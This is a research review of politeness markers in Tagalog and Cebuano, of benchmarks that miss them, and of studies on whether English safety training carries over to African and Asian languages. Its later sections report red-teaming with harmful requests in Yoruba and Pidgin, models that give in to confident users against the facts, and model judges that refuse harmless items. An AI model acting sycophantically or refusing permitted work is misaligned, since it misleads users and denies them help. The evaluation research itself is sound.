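Kess (1981), in *On the Origins of Philippine Particle/Pronominal Sociolinguistic Use*, describes the Tagalog system. *Po*, or the less formal *ho*, usually follows the first word or phrase of a sentence and adds nothing but respect. "Yes" is *oo* to a friend and *opo* to an elder. The plural "you", *kayo*, replaces the singular *ikaw* or *ka*, so a girl who asks a friend *Pumunta ka na ba?* ("Did you go?") asks her grandfather *Pumunta na po ba kayo?*

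Speakers normally use *po* with a plural pronoun. According to Kess, they combine it with the singular pronoun only in prayer or when sarcastically mocking somebody's self-importance. A model that tried to make a casual sentence polite by adding *po* without changing the pronoun could therefore sound insolent.

Cebuano speakers show respect through titles, and they address a friend and a grandmother with the same pronoun. Common titles are *Nong* for an older man, *Nang* for an older woman and *Dong* for a boy or younger man. Speakers can also soften a request with *palihog* ("please") or *lang* ("just").

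| "Open the door" | To a friend | To an older woman |
|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | *Buksan mo ang pinto.* | *Pakibuksan po ninyo ang pinto.* |
| Cebuano | *Ablihi ang pultahan.* | *Palihog ko og abli sa pultahan, Nang.* |

Araneta and Ingilan studied how Cebuano speakers agree and disagree in a radio conversation. The six expressions they analyse include the ordinary "yes", *o* or *oo*, but nothing like *opo*.

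The Inquirer column *'Binisaya'* (2011) notes that Visayan languages, including Cebuano, lack the Tagalog politeness particle *po*, and that Tagalog speakers sometimes take its absence for bad manners. The column cites Ignacio Alzina, a Spanish Jesuit who noticed the same absence in the 17th century. He thought Visayan speakers were perfectly courteous but showed it through gestures, and he found the Tagalog use of *po* excessive, like saying "sir" every few words.

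Politeness in Cebuano may be changing. In *Linguistic appropriation*, a Cebu newspaper column, Briones complains that young Cebuanos now add *po* when they speak to elders, authority figures or strangers. One column can't show how common this is; that would take a count in recorded conversation. But if the complaint is accurate, the same Cebuano sentence with *po* might sound courteous to a student and affected to the student's grandmother.

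Speakers of both languages can use respectful words without being courteous, so counting those words would not measure courtesy. Santos (2023), in *"Double padded" politeness*, found that Filipino television interviewers tend to use polite markers and plural pronouns as pseudo-politeness. Pariña and Abatayo (2007), in *It's no laughing matter*, found that honorific markers in Cebuano jokes convey sarcasm and inequality. Evasive answers can also contain respectful words. In an exchange from *The Indirectness of Filipino Communication* (2023), a professor asks whether some students' app can detect red tides. A student answers, using the respectful word *po*, that it can map the shorelines of Luzon, and the professor replies that this wasn't the question.

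### FilBench: mostly choosing, and very little Cebuano

*FILBENCH* (Miranda, Aco and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models, most from 2024 and 2025, on 12 kinds of task. The table gives the scores of the two best models and of the best one built for Southeast Asian languages.

| Score, % | Cultural knowledge | Classification and extraction | Reading | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3 | 89.0 | 80.1 | 46.5 |
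| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.8 | 87.3 | 73.0 | 33.7 |
| SEA-LION v3 70B | 76.8 | 90.0 | 53.6 | 24.0 |

GPT-4o's overall score is 72.23%, the plain average of its four category scores. (The paper's formula weights each category by its number of items, which would have given about 82%. Its tables print 72.73%, probably a typing error.)

Translation is the only category in which models have to write. It is scored with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that a translation and a reference share in the same order, rather than by the percentage of correct answers. GPT-4o's score of 46.5 is low, but native speakers who translated a sample of the items scored only about 78.

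Only six of the datasets include Cebuano, and together they contain 6,540 of the roughly 197,600 items, or about 3%. Cebuano's own share is smaller, since four of the six also contain Filipino or Tagalog. In Cebuano, models label the topic of a text, pick out names, judge which school grade a story suits, answer reading questions and translate into English. None of these tasks requires them to recognize politeness.

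Miranda and colleagues separate the languages only for Tatoeba, a collection of short everyday sentences:

| ROUGE-L | Cebuano to English, no examples | Cebuano to English, five examples | English to Filipino, no examples | English to Filipino, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 64.0 | 51.9 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1 | 58.7 | 12.1 | 60.2 |
| Sailor2 20B | 13.7 | 13.2 | 15.9 | 22.3 |
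| SEA-LION v3 8B | 9.0 | 12.3 | 1.5 | 15.1 |

These figures don't measure which language a model knows better, because the Cebuano task involves reading the language and the Filipino task involves writing it. GPT-4o's low first score for Cebuano is probably due mostly to format, since five example translations nearly double it and rewording the prompt without any examples can raise it to 44.4. The two Southeast Asian models barely improve with examples, so they probably understand much less Cebuano than GPT-4o.

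Some of the errors come from mistaking Cebuano for Tagalog. The Cebuano for "Where there is smoke, there is fire" is *Kung naay aso, naay kayo*. In Tagalog, *aso* means "dog" and *kayo* is the plural "you" that speakers use for respect. Qwen 2.5 7B translated the proverb as "If there is a dog, there is you", and Babel 83B produced a garbled sentence in Tagalog words instead of English. Miranda and colleagues attribute such mix-ups to the similarity of the two languages and the shortage of Cebuano training text. A model that makes this mistake when reading might well put the Tagalog *po* into its Cebuano when writing, but this is a guess that needs checking against model output.

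### Why a good translation score doesn't show courtesy

FilBench's reference translation of "What is your name?" is *Ano ang pangalan mo?*, with the singular *mo*. This is the right way to ask a child. To an elderly stranger, a receptionist would say *Ano po ang pangalan ninyo?* The reference has four words, the respectful version has five, and they share three in the same order, so the respectful version scores

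2 × 3 / (4 + 5) ≈ 0.67

while the casual one scores a perfect 1. The English sentence doesn't specify the listener, so neither translation is wrong. But a model that always wrote as if to a friend would do better on this item than one that was careful with strangers.

The cultural category comes only slightly closer to testing courtesy. Of its 14,802 questions, 14,042 are general-knowledge questions translated into Tagalog, including one about the degree of a field extension in algebra. An exam question is about what to do after breaking a toy that was a present from one's mother, and the obvious answer, to apologise, would be right almost anywhere. The questions that depend on Filipino manners are mainly the 150 from Kalahi, and Miranda and colleagues don't report a separate score for them.

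### Kalahi: what an average Filipino would do

For *KALAHI*, Montalan, Ngui and colleagues (2024) had four native speakers write Filipino prompts about everyday situations, with suitable and unsuitable answers. Seventeen Metro Manila residents, in three income groups, then criticised the drafts. They said the best advice often depends on details such as money or how close people are, so the team expanded its 84 prompts into 150 versions. Each version has one answer marked as best, some other suitable answers, and several unsuitable ones that might sound reasonable in another culture.

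Three native speakers who had not worked on the dataset then took the test and chose the best answer 89.1% of the time. All three chose it for 111 of the prompts, two of them for 31, and one for the remaining 8.

The team calculated the probability each model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the prompt, adjusted for length, rather than asking the model to pick from a list. They marked an item correct if the best answer scored higher than all the unsuitable ones. Guessing would score 24.3%. The nine models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters and none newer than 2024, scored between 25.3% and 46.0%.

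In one item about refusal, people close to the user are gambling at a wake and ask the user to join in. The best answer is to join, to show solidarity with the bereaved. Someone must stay awake with the body all night, gambling helps people do so, and part of the winnings goes towards the family's costs. The unsuitable answers are to tell the gamblers to stop, to refuse because a direct refusal isn't rude, and to decline because the family will appreciate the respect, though in many countries this last answer would be the respectful one.

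However, two of the three native speakers rejected the best answer too, perhaps because of their own views on gambling, as the team suggests. A model that gets this item wrong therefore does no worse than most of the speakers. The item also leaves out the tactful option for someone who disapproves of gambling, which is to go home, saying they have to be up early.

In a shortened version of another prompt, relatives invite the user to drink with them. Gemma 2 9B suggested an excuse of this kind, *May pasok bukas kaya hindi ako makakapag-inom* ("I have school tomorrow so I can't drink"). The excuse is polite except that it lacks *po*, which a student would normally add when speaking to an uncle, and the scoring doesn't check for this. In the full version, the user is in high school, and the test's best answer is to try a little if a parent agrees and the relatives can keep watch. Many developers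 would want a model to advise against this, so a wrong answer may show caution about alcohol rather than ignorance of manners.

Native speakers also rated answers that four of the models wrote to 60 of the prompts. The table shows how many answers at least two of three raters accepted.

| | Multiple choice, % | Coherent, of 60 | Advice a Filipino could follow, of 60 | Inoffensive, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
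| SeaLLMs 3 7B | 46.0 | 33 | 23 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 39 | 34 | 58 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 43.3 | 22 | 15 | 59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.7 | 59 | 45 | 59 |

Gemma 2 had the lowest multiple-choice score of the four models but gave by far the most usable advice. It got only eight fewer questions right than SeaLLMs 3 out of 150, which could be luck, but its lead in written answers is too large to be luck. Montalan and colleagues conclude that models with explicit Filipino support give more culturally relevant answers. These ratings are evidence against that, since the two models with such support, SeaLLMs 3 and Qwen 2, were rated lowest.

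The "inoffensive" column is nearly useless as a measure of courtesy. Qwen 2's answers were coherent only 22 times but inoffensive 59 times, so the raters must have marked many incoherent answers as inoffensive. The exception was its answer to a nine-year-old who asks what to do when a grandmother holds out her hand at a family reunion. The child should take the hand and touch it to their own forehead, a gesture called *mano*, but Qwen 2 suggested thanking her with a sentence that began with an obscenity.

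Kalahi does not test whether a model uses the respect particles. The model acts as an adviser, so it can describe the *mano* correctly without producing *Mano po*, the words that go with it. The example answers in the paper address the user with the singular *ka* or *mo* and no *po*, even when the user is an adult. The test also reflects the customs of Metro Manila, as the team acknowledges, and a family in Cebu may do some things differently.

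### Batayan: correcting the translation

Many test items in smaller languages begin as English sentences. For *BATAYAN* (Montalan, Layacan et al., 2025), a benchmark of eight tasks in Tagalog and Taglish, the everyday mixture of Tagalog and English, native speakers checked and rewrote such items. *BATAYAN* reports that machine translations were often grammatical but "pragmatically-awkward". For "The CCTV would certainly send a strong signal", the existing translation was *Ang CCTV ay tiyak na magpapadala ng malakas na hudyat*. Its verb means sending an object somewhere, *hudyat* suggests a signal to start, and the construction with *ay* is unusual outside formal language. The native speakers' version, *Tiyak na maghahatid ang CCTV ng malakas na pahiwatig*, uses the usual word order and refers to conveying a warning.

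Test designers should copy this step, but, as with the corrected prompts in *Kakugo*, it improves fluency without supplying a missing listener.

None of the eight tasks tests politeness. The closest is detecting toxic tweets about Philippine elections, on which the best of the eight small models reached an F1 of 73.1%. But a tweet that isn't toxic can still be impolite, for example if it addresses an elderly senator as *ikaw*, the familiar form of "you". Low scores can also be uninformative. Aya Expanse 8B scored 2.0% on causal reasoning questions with two options, where guessing should give about 50%, because it mostly failed to handle instructions in Filipino.

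### A test for Cebuano

None of the three benchmarks tests courtesy in Cebuano, and native speakers of Filipino checked FilBench's answers. The published results cover models only up to 2025. All three benchmarks have public leaderboards that may include newer models, but only on the same tasks.

A dedicated test is feasible, as Unggah-Ungguh showed for Javanese. Cebuano has no fixed speech levels to label, so the test would have to rely on speakers' judgements. Cebuano speakers of different ages would write short scenes in Cebuano, specifying who is talking to whom, and the model would write the next line. Some speakers would write lines for the same scenes as a native-speaker baseline, and others would rate all the lines without knowing which came from the model. Requests would be a good place to start because *Politeness and Cebuano directives a linguistic and socio-cultural study* (Mascuñana,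 2007) has already examined them using Brown and Levinson's theory.

Suppose a young receptionist at a clinic in Cebu has to ask an elderly man his name. These are four lines that a model might write, though Cebuano speakers should check the wording before anyone used them:

| Line | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| *Unsay imong ngalan, Nong?* | none |
| *Unsay imong ngalan?* | no title, so possibly curt |
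| *Unsay imong ngalan, Dong?* | a title for someone much younger |
| *Unsa po ang imong ngalan?* | respect marked in the Tagalog way |

The line with *Dong* should get low ratings from everyone. The one without a title is harder to judge, because a warm voice could make it polite. A speaker of Hiligaynon, a related language, makes this point in Daily Guardian's *When an Ilonggo starts adding po*, after being told off in Manila for leaving out *po*. A chatbot that answers in text has no tone of voice, so it may need the title more than a person does.

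Younger and older speakers would need to rate the line with *po* separately. Comparing the model's lines with lines the speakers wrote themselves would show whether its use of *po* reflects a new Cebuano habit or comes from Tagalog. If speakers under 25 used *po* in 20% of their lines and the model used it in 70%, most of the model's *po* would come from Tagalog.

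## Whether safety and courtesy training done in English carries over

Developers do most of their safety and courtesy training with English examples, so someone who writes to a chatbot in Yoruba relies on behavior the model learned mostly in English. Refusing harmful requests, keeping a correct answer when the user objects, and speaking courteously each need separate evidence that they carry over. A model could refuse to help with a fraud but address an elderly user as it would a child, or greet that user correctly and then agree that antibiotics cure colds.

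### Refusing harmful requests

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 400 plainly worded harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The requests covered abuse of ethnic and religious groups, dangerous instructions, political manipulation and stereotypes. A Yoruba linguist corrected a machine translation of the requests, and a native speaker translated them into Pidgin from scratch.

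For each language, two native speakers then judged a sample of 120 answers from each model. They marked whether each answer was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether it showed that the model had understood. The safety gap in the last column is the share of harmful answers in Yoruba or Pidgin minus the share in English.

| English / Yoruba / Pidgin | Refused, % | Harmful, % | Understood, % | Gap in Yoruba / Pidgin, points |
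|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 55 / 67 | 13 / 6 / 12 | 98 / 92 / 98 | −7 / −1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 / 1 / 37 | 18 / 41 / 23 | 50 / 72 / 55 | +23 / +5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 0 / 36 | 16 / 31 / 31 | 74 / 31 / 68 | +15 / +15 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 1 / 27 | 13 / 1 / 28 | 99 / 8 / 87 | −12 / +15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 0 / 8 | 34 / 11 / 46 | 82 / 8 / 50 | −23 / +12 |
| Aya 101 | 5 / 0 / 4 | 60 / 25 / 48 | 68 / 28 / 52 | −35 / −12 |

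GPT-4o mini is the clearest case of safety training that didn't carry over. It understood most of the Yoruba requests but refused almost none of them, and it gave more than twice as many harmful answers as in English. The training carried over most clearly in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which understood nearly all the Yoruba requests and refused more than half of them.

Anyanwu and colleagues' figures are more mixed than their conclusion that English safety training does not transfer to Yoruba or Pidgin. The share of harmful answers rose for four of the six models in Pidgin but only two in Yoruba. In the abstract, they also contrast a 69% refusal rate in English with 0% in Yoruba, but these figures come from different models.

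In Pidgin, the result depends on the kind of request. On average, the six models refused dangerous instructions 52% of the time and gave harmful answers 27% of the time in both English and Pidgin. For stereotypes, harmful answers rose from 26% in English to 44% in Pidgin. The models may recognise dangerous requests in Pidgin because Pidgin shares so much vocabulary with English, but have more trouble spotting a slur or a generalisation about a Nigerian group.

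### When a model seems safe because it doesn't understand

Four models have a negative gap in Yoruba, which would normally mean that they are safer in Yoruba than in English. For three of them, the better explanation is comprehension failure. An invented model that receives 100 harmful requests in each of two languages shows how this works:

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Understood and refused | 80 | 5 |
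| Understood and answered harmfully | 20 | 15 |
| Not understood, so the answer was gibberish | 0 | 80 |

The model gave fewer harmful answers in the other language than in English, 15 against 20, because it understood fewer requests. It understood only 20 requests in that language and answered 15 of them harmfully, a rate of 75%, compared with 20% in English. If further training in the language let it understand 80 requests and the rate stayed the same, it would give 60 harmful answers.

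Qwen3 32B similarly gave harmful answers to 1% of the Yoruba requests and understood only 8% of them. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes repeated the request instead of answering it, and Aya 101 answered one request by repeating *ẹ káàbọ̀*, the respectful "welcome". The AfriNORM errors in Yoruba may also come from poor comprehension.

Dividing the harmful answers by the understood ones, as in the invented example, would not correct the published scores for this. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba requests but understood only 8%, so some of its harmful answers must have been counted as not understood. A model that repeats an insulting request would give such an answer, because the annotators counted slurs as harmful.

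The English scores have problems too. GPT-4o mini scored 72% for understanding in Yoruba and 50% in English, but it is very unlikely to understand Yoruba better. It refused 47% of the English requests, and the annotators may have marked many of those refusals as not understood because a short "I can't help with that" doesn't show that the model understood the request. Gemini 2.0 Flash's helpfulness score in English is also doubtful. A refusal was supposed to score zero, but the model refused 69% of the requests and was rated helpful on 48%, which adds up to more than 100%.

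The study may also have missed some Yoruba refusals. A program first flagged likely refusals by looking for set phrases, and people then confirmed them. A tactful refusal that changes the subject or suggests something better may contain none of those phrases. The figures imply that at least 30% (72 − 41 − 1) of GPT-4o mini's Yoruba answers showed understanding, did no harm and were not counted as refusals. Some of these could have been indirect refusals, which the model judge in the Farsi safety tests also tended to miss.

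### Newer models

All six models date from 2025 or earlier. The study closest to a retest is *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), which tested several 2026 models in ten African languages, including Yoruba. Its design deals with comprehension better. Each scene comes with two harmful requests and two harmless ones, so a model that produces gibberish also fails on the harmless requests. *AfriGuard* labels answers "incidental non-assistance" if they do no harm only because they are incoherent or off topic, and doesn't count them as safe.

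A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the answers from 0 to 100:

| African languages / English | Handling of risk | Quality of language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 / 98.8 | 86.2 / 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 / 87.8 | 69.0 / 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 / 87.5 | 46.8 / 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 / 76.0 | 8.4 / 74.1 |

The safety gap has nearly closed for the best model, but it is still 19 points for Gemma 4 31B and 44 for the old Llama. In every row, the language score falls further than the safety score, which suggests that a model's ability to recognize what to refuse carries over better than its ability to word the refusal well.

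These are averages over ten languages, so the results for Yoruba could be better or worse. The judge comes from the same developer as the top model, which may have raised that model's score. Yoruba speakers who checked a sample accepted 87% of the judge's labels for safety and quality and 90% of its labels for behaviour, compared with 92% to 96% for Amharic and Swahili.

While trying out other models as judges, Azime and colleagues also happened to find that models can become more cautious outside English. Some failed or refused to judge harmful items. Gemini 3.8 Flash returned no judgement on 5% of these items in English but 36% in the African languages. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 63% and 71% on harmful items, and 3% and 11% on harmless ones. Judging an answer is a different task from answering a user, and a separate filter may have blocked some of these requests. Still, models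 trained on less text in a language do not always refuse too little.

### Applying a written policy

Many companies use a second model to check whether a chatbot's replies follow their rules. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on this task in ten African languages. The test started from questions that 155 African professionals, such as health workers, lawyers and religious leaders, had written to expose problems. GPT-5 turned each question into a short policy, and other models wrote conversations that followed or broke it. The tested models had to judge whether each conversation followed the policy.

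| F1, % | All in English | Conversation in African language, policy in English | All in African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Eleven of the 15 models did better with the policy in English than with a translated one. A company that checks a Yoruba chatbot should therefore probably leave its rules in English, at least with models like these, none of which is from 2026.

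The two gpt-oss models allow a rough comparison of a model before and after extra safety training. The training made little difference when the policy was in English, but lowered performance by almost 13 points when everything was in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training can tie a model too closely to English patterns. That may be right for this model, but the 20-billion-parameter version of the same pair gained about 3 points.

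Poor translations may explain part of the drop from the second column to the third. The researchers translated the policies with Google Translate, and the Yoruba ones had an average quality score of 54%, compared with 92% for the Yoruba conversations. They discarded the worst pairs, which left 144 of 317 in Yoruba, but they had samples checked in only four of the languages, by one person per language. A model that judges policies well may still answer harmful requests itself, so these results add little to the evidence on refusal.

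### Training experiments

Comparing finished models can't show whether English training caused their safe answers, because developers seldom disclose which languages they trained on. Experiments that change only the training are more useful.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) covers 12 European languages and concludes that safety training does not reliably carry over from English. Llama 70B stayed safe across languages, but smaller models struggled, especially in languages with less text.

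*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) includes two of the languages discussed here. It reports how often Qwen3 8B gave unsafe answers before and after preference tuning, on two sets of harmful requests:

| Unsafe answers before / after, % | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 22.2 / 15.6 | 21.8 / 15.0 |
| Javanese | 19.7 / 23.2 | 18.0 / 17.0 |
| Swahili | 94.9 / 94.9 | 97.2 / 97.8 |

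Tuning helped in Bengali and had no clear effect in Javanese. The Swahili figures are so extreme that they may reflect something other than the tuning, perhaps a scorer that treats incoherent answers as unsafe. These results count as transfer only for languages that were not in the tuning data.

Tuning in the target language does not fully solve the problem either. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained models on Hausa examples. Supervised fine-tuning made them more fluent and more likely to refuse harmful requests. Preference tuning made their refusals more precise but did not reward good writing. No version was safe, helpful and fluent at once. The paper concludes that the decision to refuse transfers more easily than the language skill needed to write the refusal, which fits the AfriGuard scores.

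Training a weaker model to copy a stronger model's refusals can make it easier to attack. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, reports one team's finding that copying the refusals without filtering them raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 points. The team attributed the increase to ambiguity in the stronger model's refusals.

### Keeping a correct answer when the user objects

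A courteous model can be too agreeable and side with the user against the facts, which researchers call sycophancy. In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) tested seven open models for this in Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Twi and Yoruba. The models had 8 to 12 billion parameters, and all but one were from 2024 or 2025. Each model answered the same 100 four-option questions in all six languages. Whenever a model answered correctly, the researchers named a wrong option and counted how often the model switched to it.

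In one experiment, the follow-up messages were in the same language as the question. The model had three chances to switch:

| Follow-up message | Switched to the named wrong option, % |
|---|---|
| Asks the question again, naming no option | 14.5 |
| Names the wrong option but says not to rely on it | 27.6 |
| Says an earlier answer suggested it, and asks the model to check | 38.6 |
| Says it is correct | 67.8 |

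A second experiment separated the user's confidence from the request to check. The questions and options stayed in the African language, but the follow-ups were in English, and the model had one chance to switch:

| Switched, % | No request to check | Request to check |
|---|---|---|
| User calls the option possible | 54.1 | 26.8 |
| User calls the option correct | 74.7 | 67.0 |

Asking the model to check halved the switching when the user sounded unsure, but barely reduced it when the user sounded certain. Averaged over both columns, certainty increased switching by 30.4 points. In a separate test on questions the models had first got wrong, certainty had about the same effect whether the named option was true or false. The models seem to have followed the user's confidence largely regardless of whether the user was right.

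Many of the correct first answers may have been lucky guesses. Only 1,415 of the 4,200 first answers (34%) were correct, and random guessing would get 25%. If the models guessed at random whenever they lacked the knowledge to answer, about 12% of all answers came from knowledge and another 22% were correct by chance. About two thirds of the correct answers would then be luck, and abandoning a lucky guess is hardly sycophancy. Awuni and colleagues partly addressed this by asking the questions again with the options in a different order. Among the 611 answers that were still correct, certainty added 34.8 points, so luck does not explain its effect.

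The wording of the follow-up mattered greatly. Three English versions gave effects from 20.1 to 42.5 points, and in Twi, rewording the message cut Qwen3 8B's switching from 70.8% to 4.2%. The Yoruba wording is especially uncertain. Two reviewers per language checked six message templates, and the Yoruba reviewers agreed on whether a template needed changes for only two of the six (a kappa of 0). Across all six languages, reviewers agreed on 29 of 36 templates. Six templates are too few to measure agreement well, and the researchers settled every dispute before testing. But some of the disagreements in the study were about how certain a message sounded, which is what the experiment varied.

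*AfriSyCo* has no version with English questions, so it can't show whether firmness learned in English carries over. It does include Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. When the user sounded certain, the rate at which the model gave in rose by 45.0 points before training and 12.6 after. The smaller increase could mean that training made the model firmer, or that the trained model already gave in so often that certainty could add little. The two versions also received the conversation in different formats, which may account for some of the difference.

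Two other studies include English or other well-resourced languages, and their results suggest different answers. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six models in 38 languages. They prepared two replies to each opinion, one agreeing and one declining or disagreeing, and recorded which reply the model assigned a higher probability. All six models favoured the agreeing reply more often in languages that are nearly absent from training, such as Khmer and Lao, than in well-resourced ones, by 11 to 36 points. Gemma 3 12B and Sarvam-M, whose developers had trained them for many more languages, showed no such gap in a middle group that includes Hindi and Tamil, but this benefit did not extend to languages outside that training.

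This method avoids grading bad prose, but a model's failure to understand can still distort the results. A reply that agrees will often repeat words from the user's message, and that alone may lead a model that understands nothing to assign it a higher probability. The gap was also about the same for harmless and dangerous topics, as expected if the model could not tell them apart. The same failure to understand that makes a model look safe in a refusal test can therefore make it look sycophantic in this one.

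*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) distinguishes models that answered correctly and then abandoned the answer under pressure from models that never answered correctly. It tested them on two sets of factual questions in English and five other well-resourced languages. Models did not keep their correct answers most reliably in English. On one set, Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English but only 10% in Japanese, although it initially answered slightly fewer questions correctly in Japanese. GPT-5.4 mini, a 2026 model, abandoned between 14% and 30% in every language tested.

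A speaker can hold firm without being rude. The Yoruba son who reminded his father where the money had gone stuck to the facts and still addressed him with the respectful *ẹ*. None of these studies scored whether models were polite when they kept their answers.

### Toxicity, the best case for transfer

No published study seems to have tuned a model for courtesy in English and then tested whether it marks respect correctly in another language. The closest success is in reducing toxic language. Li, Yong and Bach (*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, 2024) tuned several models on 24,576 pairs of English continuations, one toxic and one harmless. They had the models continue hostile openings in 17 languages, each opening 25 times, and counted how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

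| At least one toxic continuation, % | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 |

This is strong evidence that English preference tuning can change a model's output in other languages. The researchers traced the change to neurons that respond to toxic text in many languages. Tuning in English makes these neurons less active in all of those languages. The tuning also made the text slightly less natural.

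mGPT's toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Transfer was stronger for languages in which the model could match sentences to their English translations, so Yoruba and Javanese might benefit less. Neither was among the 17 languages tested, all of which had an automatic toxicity scorer.

Making a model less toxic does not necessarily make it courteous. *Tor nam ki?* ("What is your name?") contains no slur or threat, so making toxic words less likely would not stop a model from saying it to an elderly patient. To be courteous, the model has to replace the familiar *tor* with the polite *apnar*. English training pairs never differ in this way because English has only one "you".

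### Can a general manner carry over?

Courtesy might still transfer indirectly if models store something like formality in a form that many languages share, and there is some evidence that they do. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) identified internal features linked to informal language in three languages. Strengthening these features as the model wrote made its text less formal, including in six languages not used to find them. *Personality Vector* (2025) trained personality traits on English dialogue and transferred them to Korean and Chinese models, which changed in the intended direction.

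*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of 11 languages, found that English word lists can also shift the tone of text in other languages from negative to positive. For Gemma 3, lists in several languages worked better than English ones in the lower-resource languages. All three studies intervene directly in a model, so they show that a manner can carry over between languages, but they don't show that ordinary preference tuning makes this happen.

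A shared sense of formality could also make courtesy worse. If English tuning made a model more formal in every language, it would use *apni* more often with everyone, including children, even though courtesy in these languages means matching the form to the person. That could be one cause of the over-politeness that Sijan and colleagues found in Bengali.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a training criterion such as "respectfulness" can't mean the same thing in every language, because in Japanese or Korean it depends on who is speaking to whom. The survey recommends separate criteria for universal qualities, such as accuracy, and local ones, such as formality. It also cites a kappa of only about 0.3 for the consistency of model judges' scores across languages, so a judge that rewards courtesy well in English may reward the wrong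 thing in Javanese.

### Why better multilingual models don't settle it

A model that gets better at Yoruba overall will probably also make fewer pronoun mistakes, but the improvement could come from more Yoruba text, a larger model or courtesy training. A model can also improve in some areas while getting worse in others. When Azime and colleagues fine-tuned one small model on safe replies in English and African languages, its score for handling risk in the African languages rose from 50.5 to 73.9 and its language score rose from 39.4 to 55.0, but its score for cultural understanding fell from 58.2 to 47.8.

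The studies that compare models before and after tuning do not measure whether safety or courtesy training in English carries over to other languages. Zhao and Hawkins made the comparison only in English. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) compared Llama 2 70B with its base version, but varied the user's politeness rather than the model's. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) comes closest to isolating manner, because it trained five models specifically to sound warmer. The models also became less reliable and more sycophantic, so a developer who improves courtesy this way should check that the model still answers correctly.

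A direct test would start with a base model and tune it on English replies that differ only in courtesy. A second copy, tuned on English replies that differ only in accuracy, would show how much any tuning helps. Both copies would then complete sentences in Yoruba, Javanese or Bengali addressed to different people. Here are two invented results for the Yoruba pronoun:

| Correct pronoun, % | To elders | To friends |
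|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50 | 70 |
| After tuning, first possible result | 80 | 40 |
| After tuning, second possible result | 80 | 75 |

The two results look equally good for elders. In the first, though, the model has only started using *ẹ* more often with everyone, so its improvement with elders is offset by a decline with friends. Only the second would show that the model had become better at distinguishing elders from friends.
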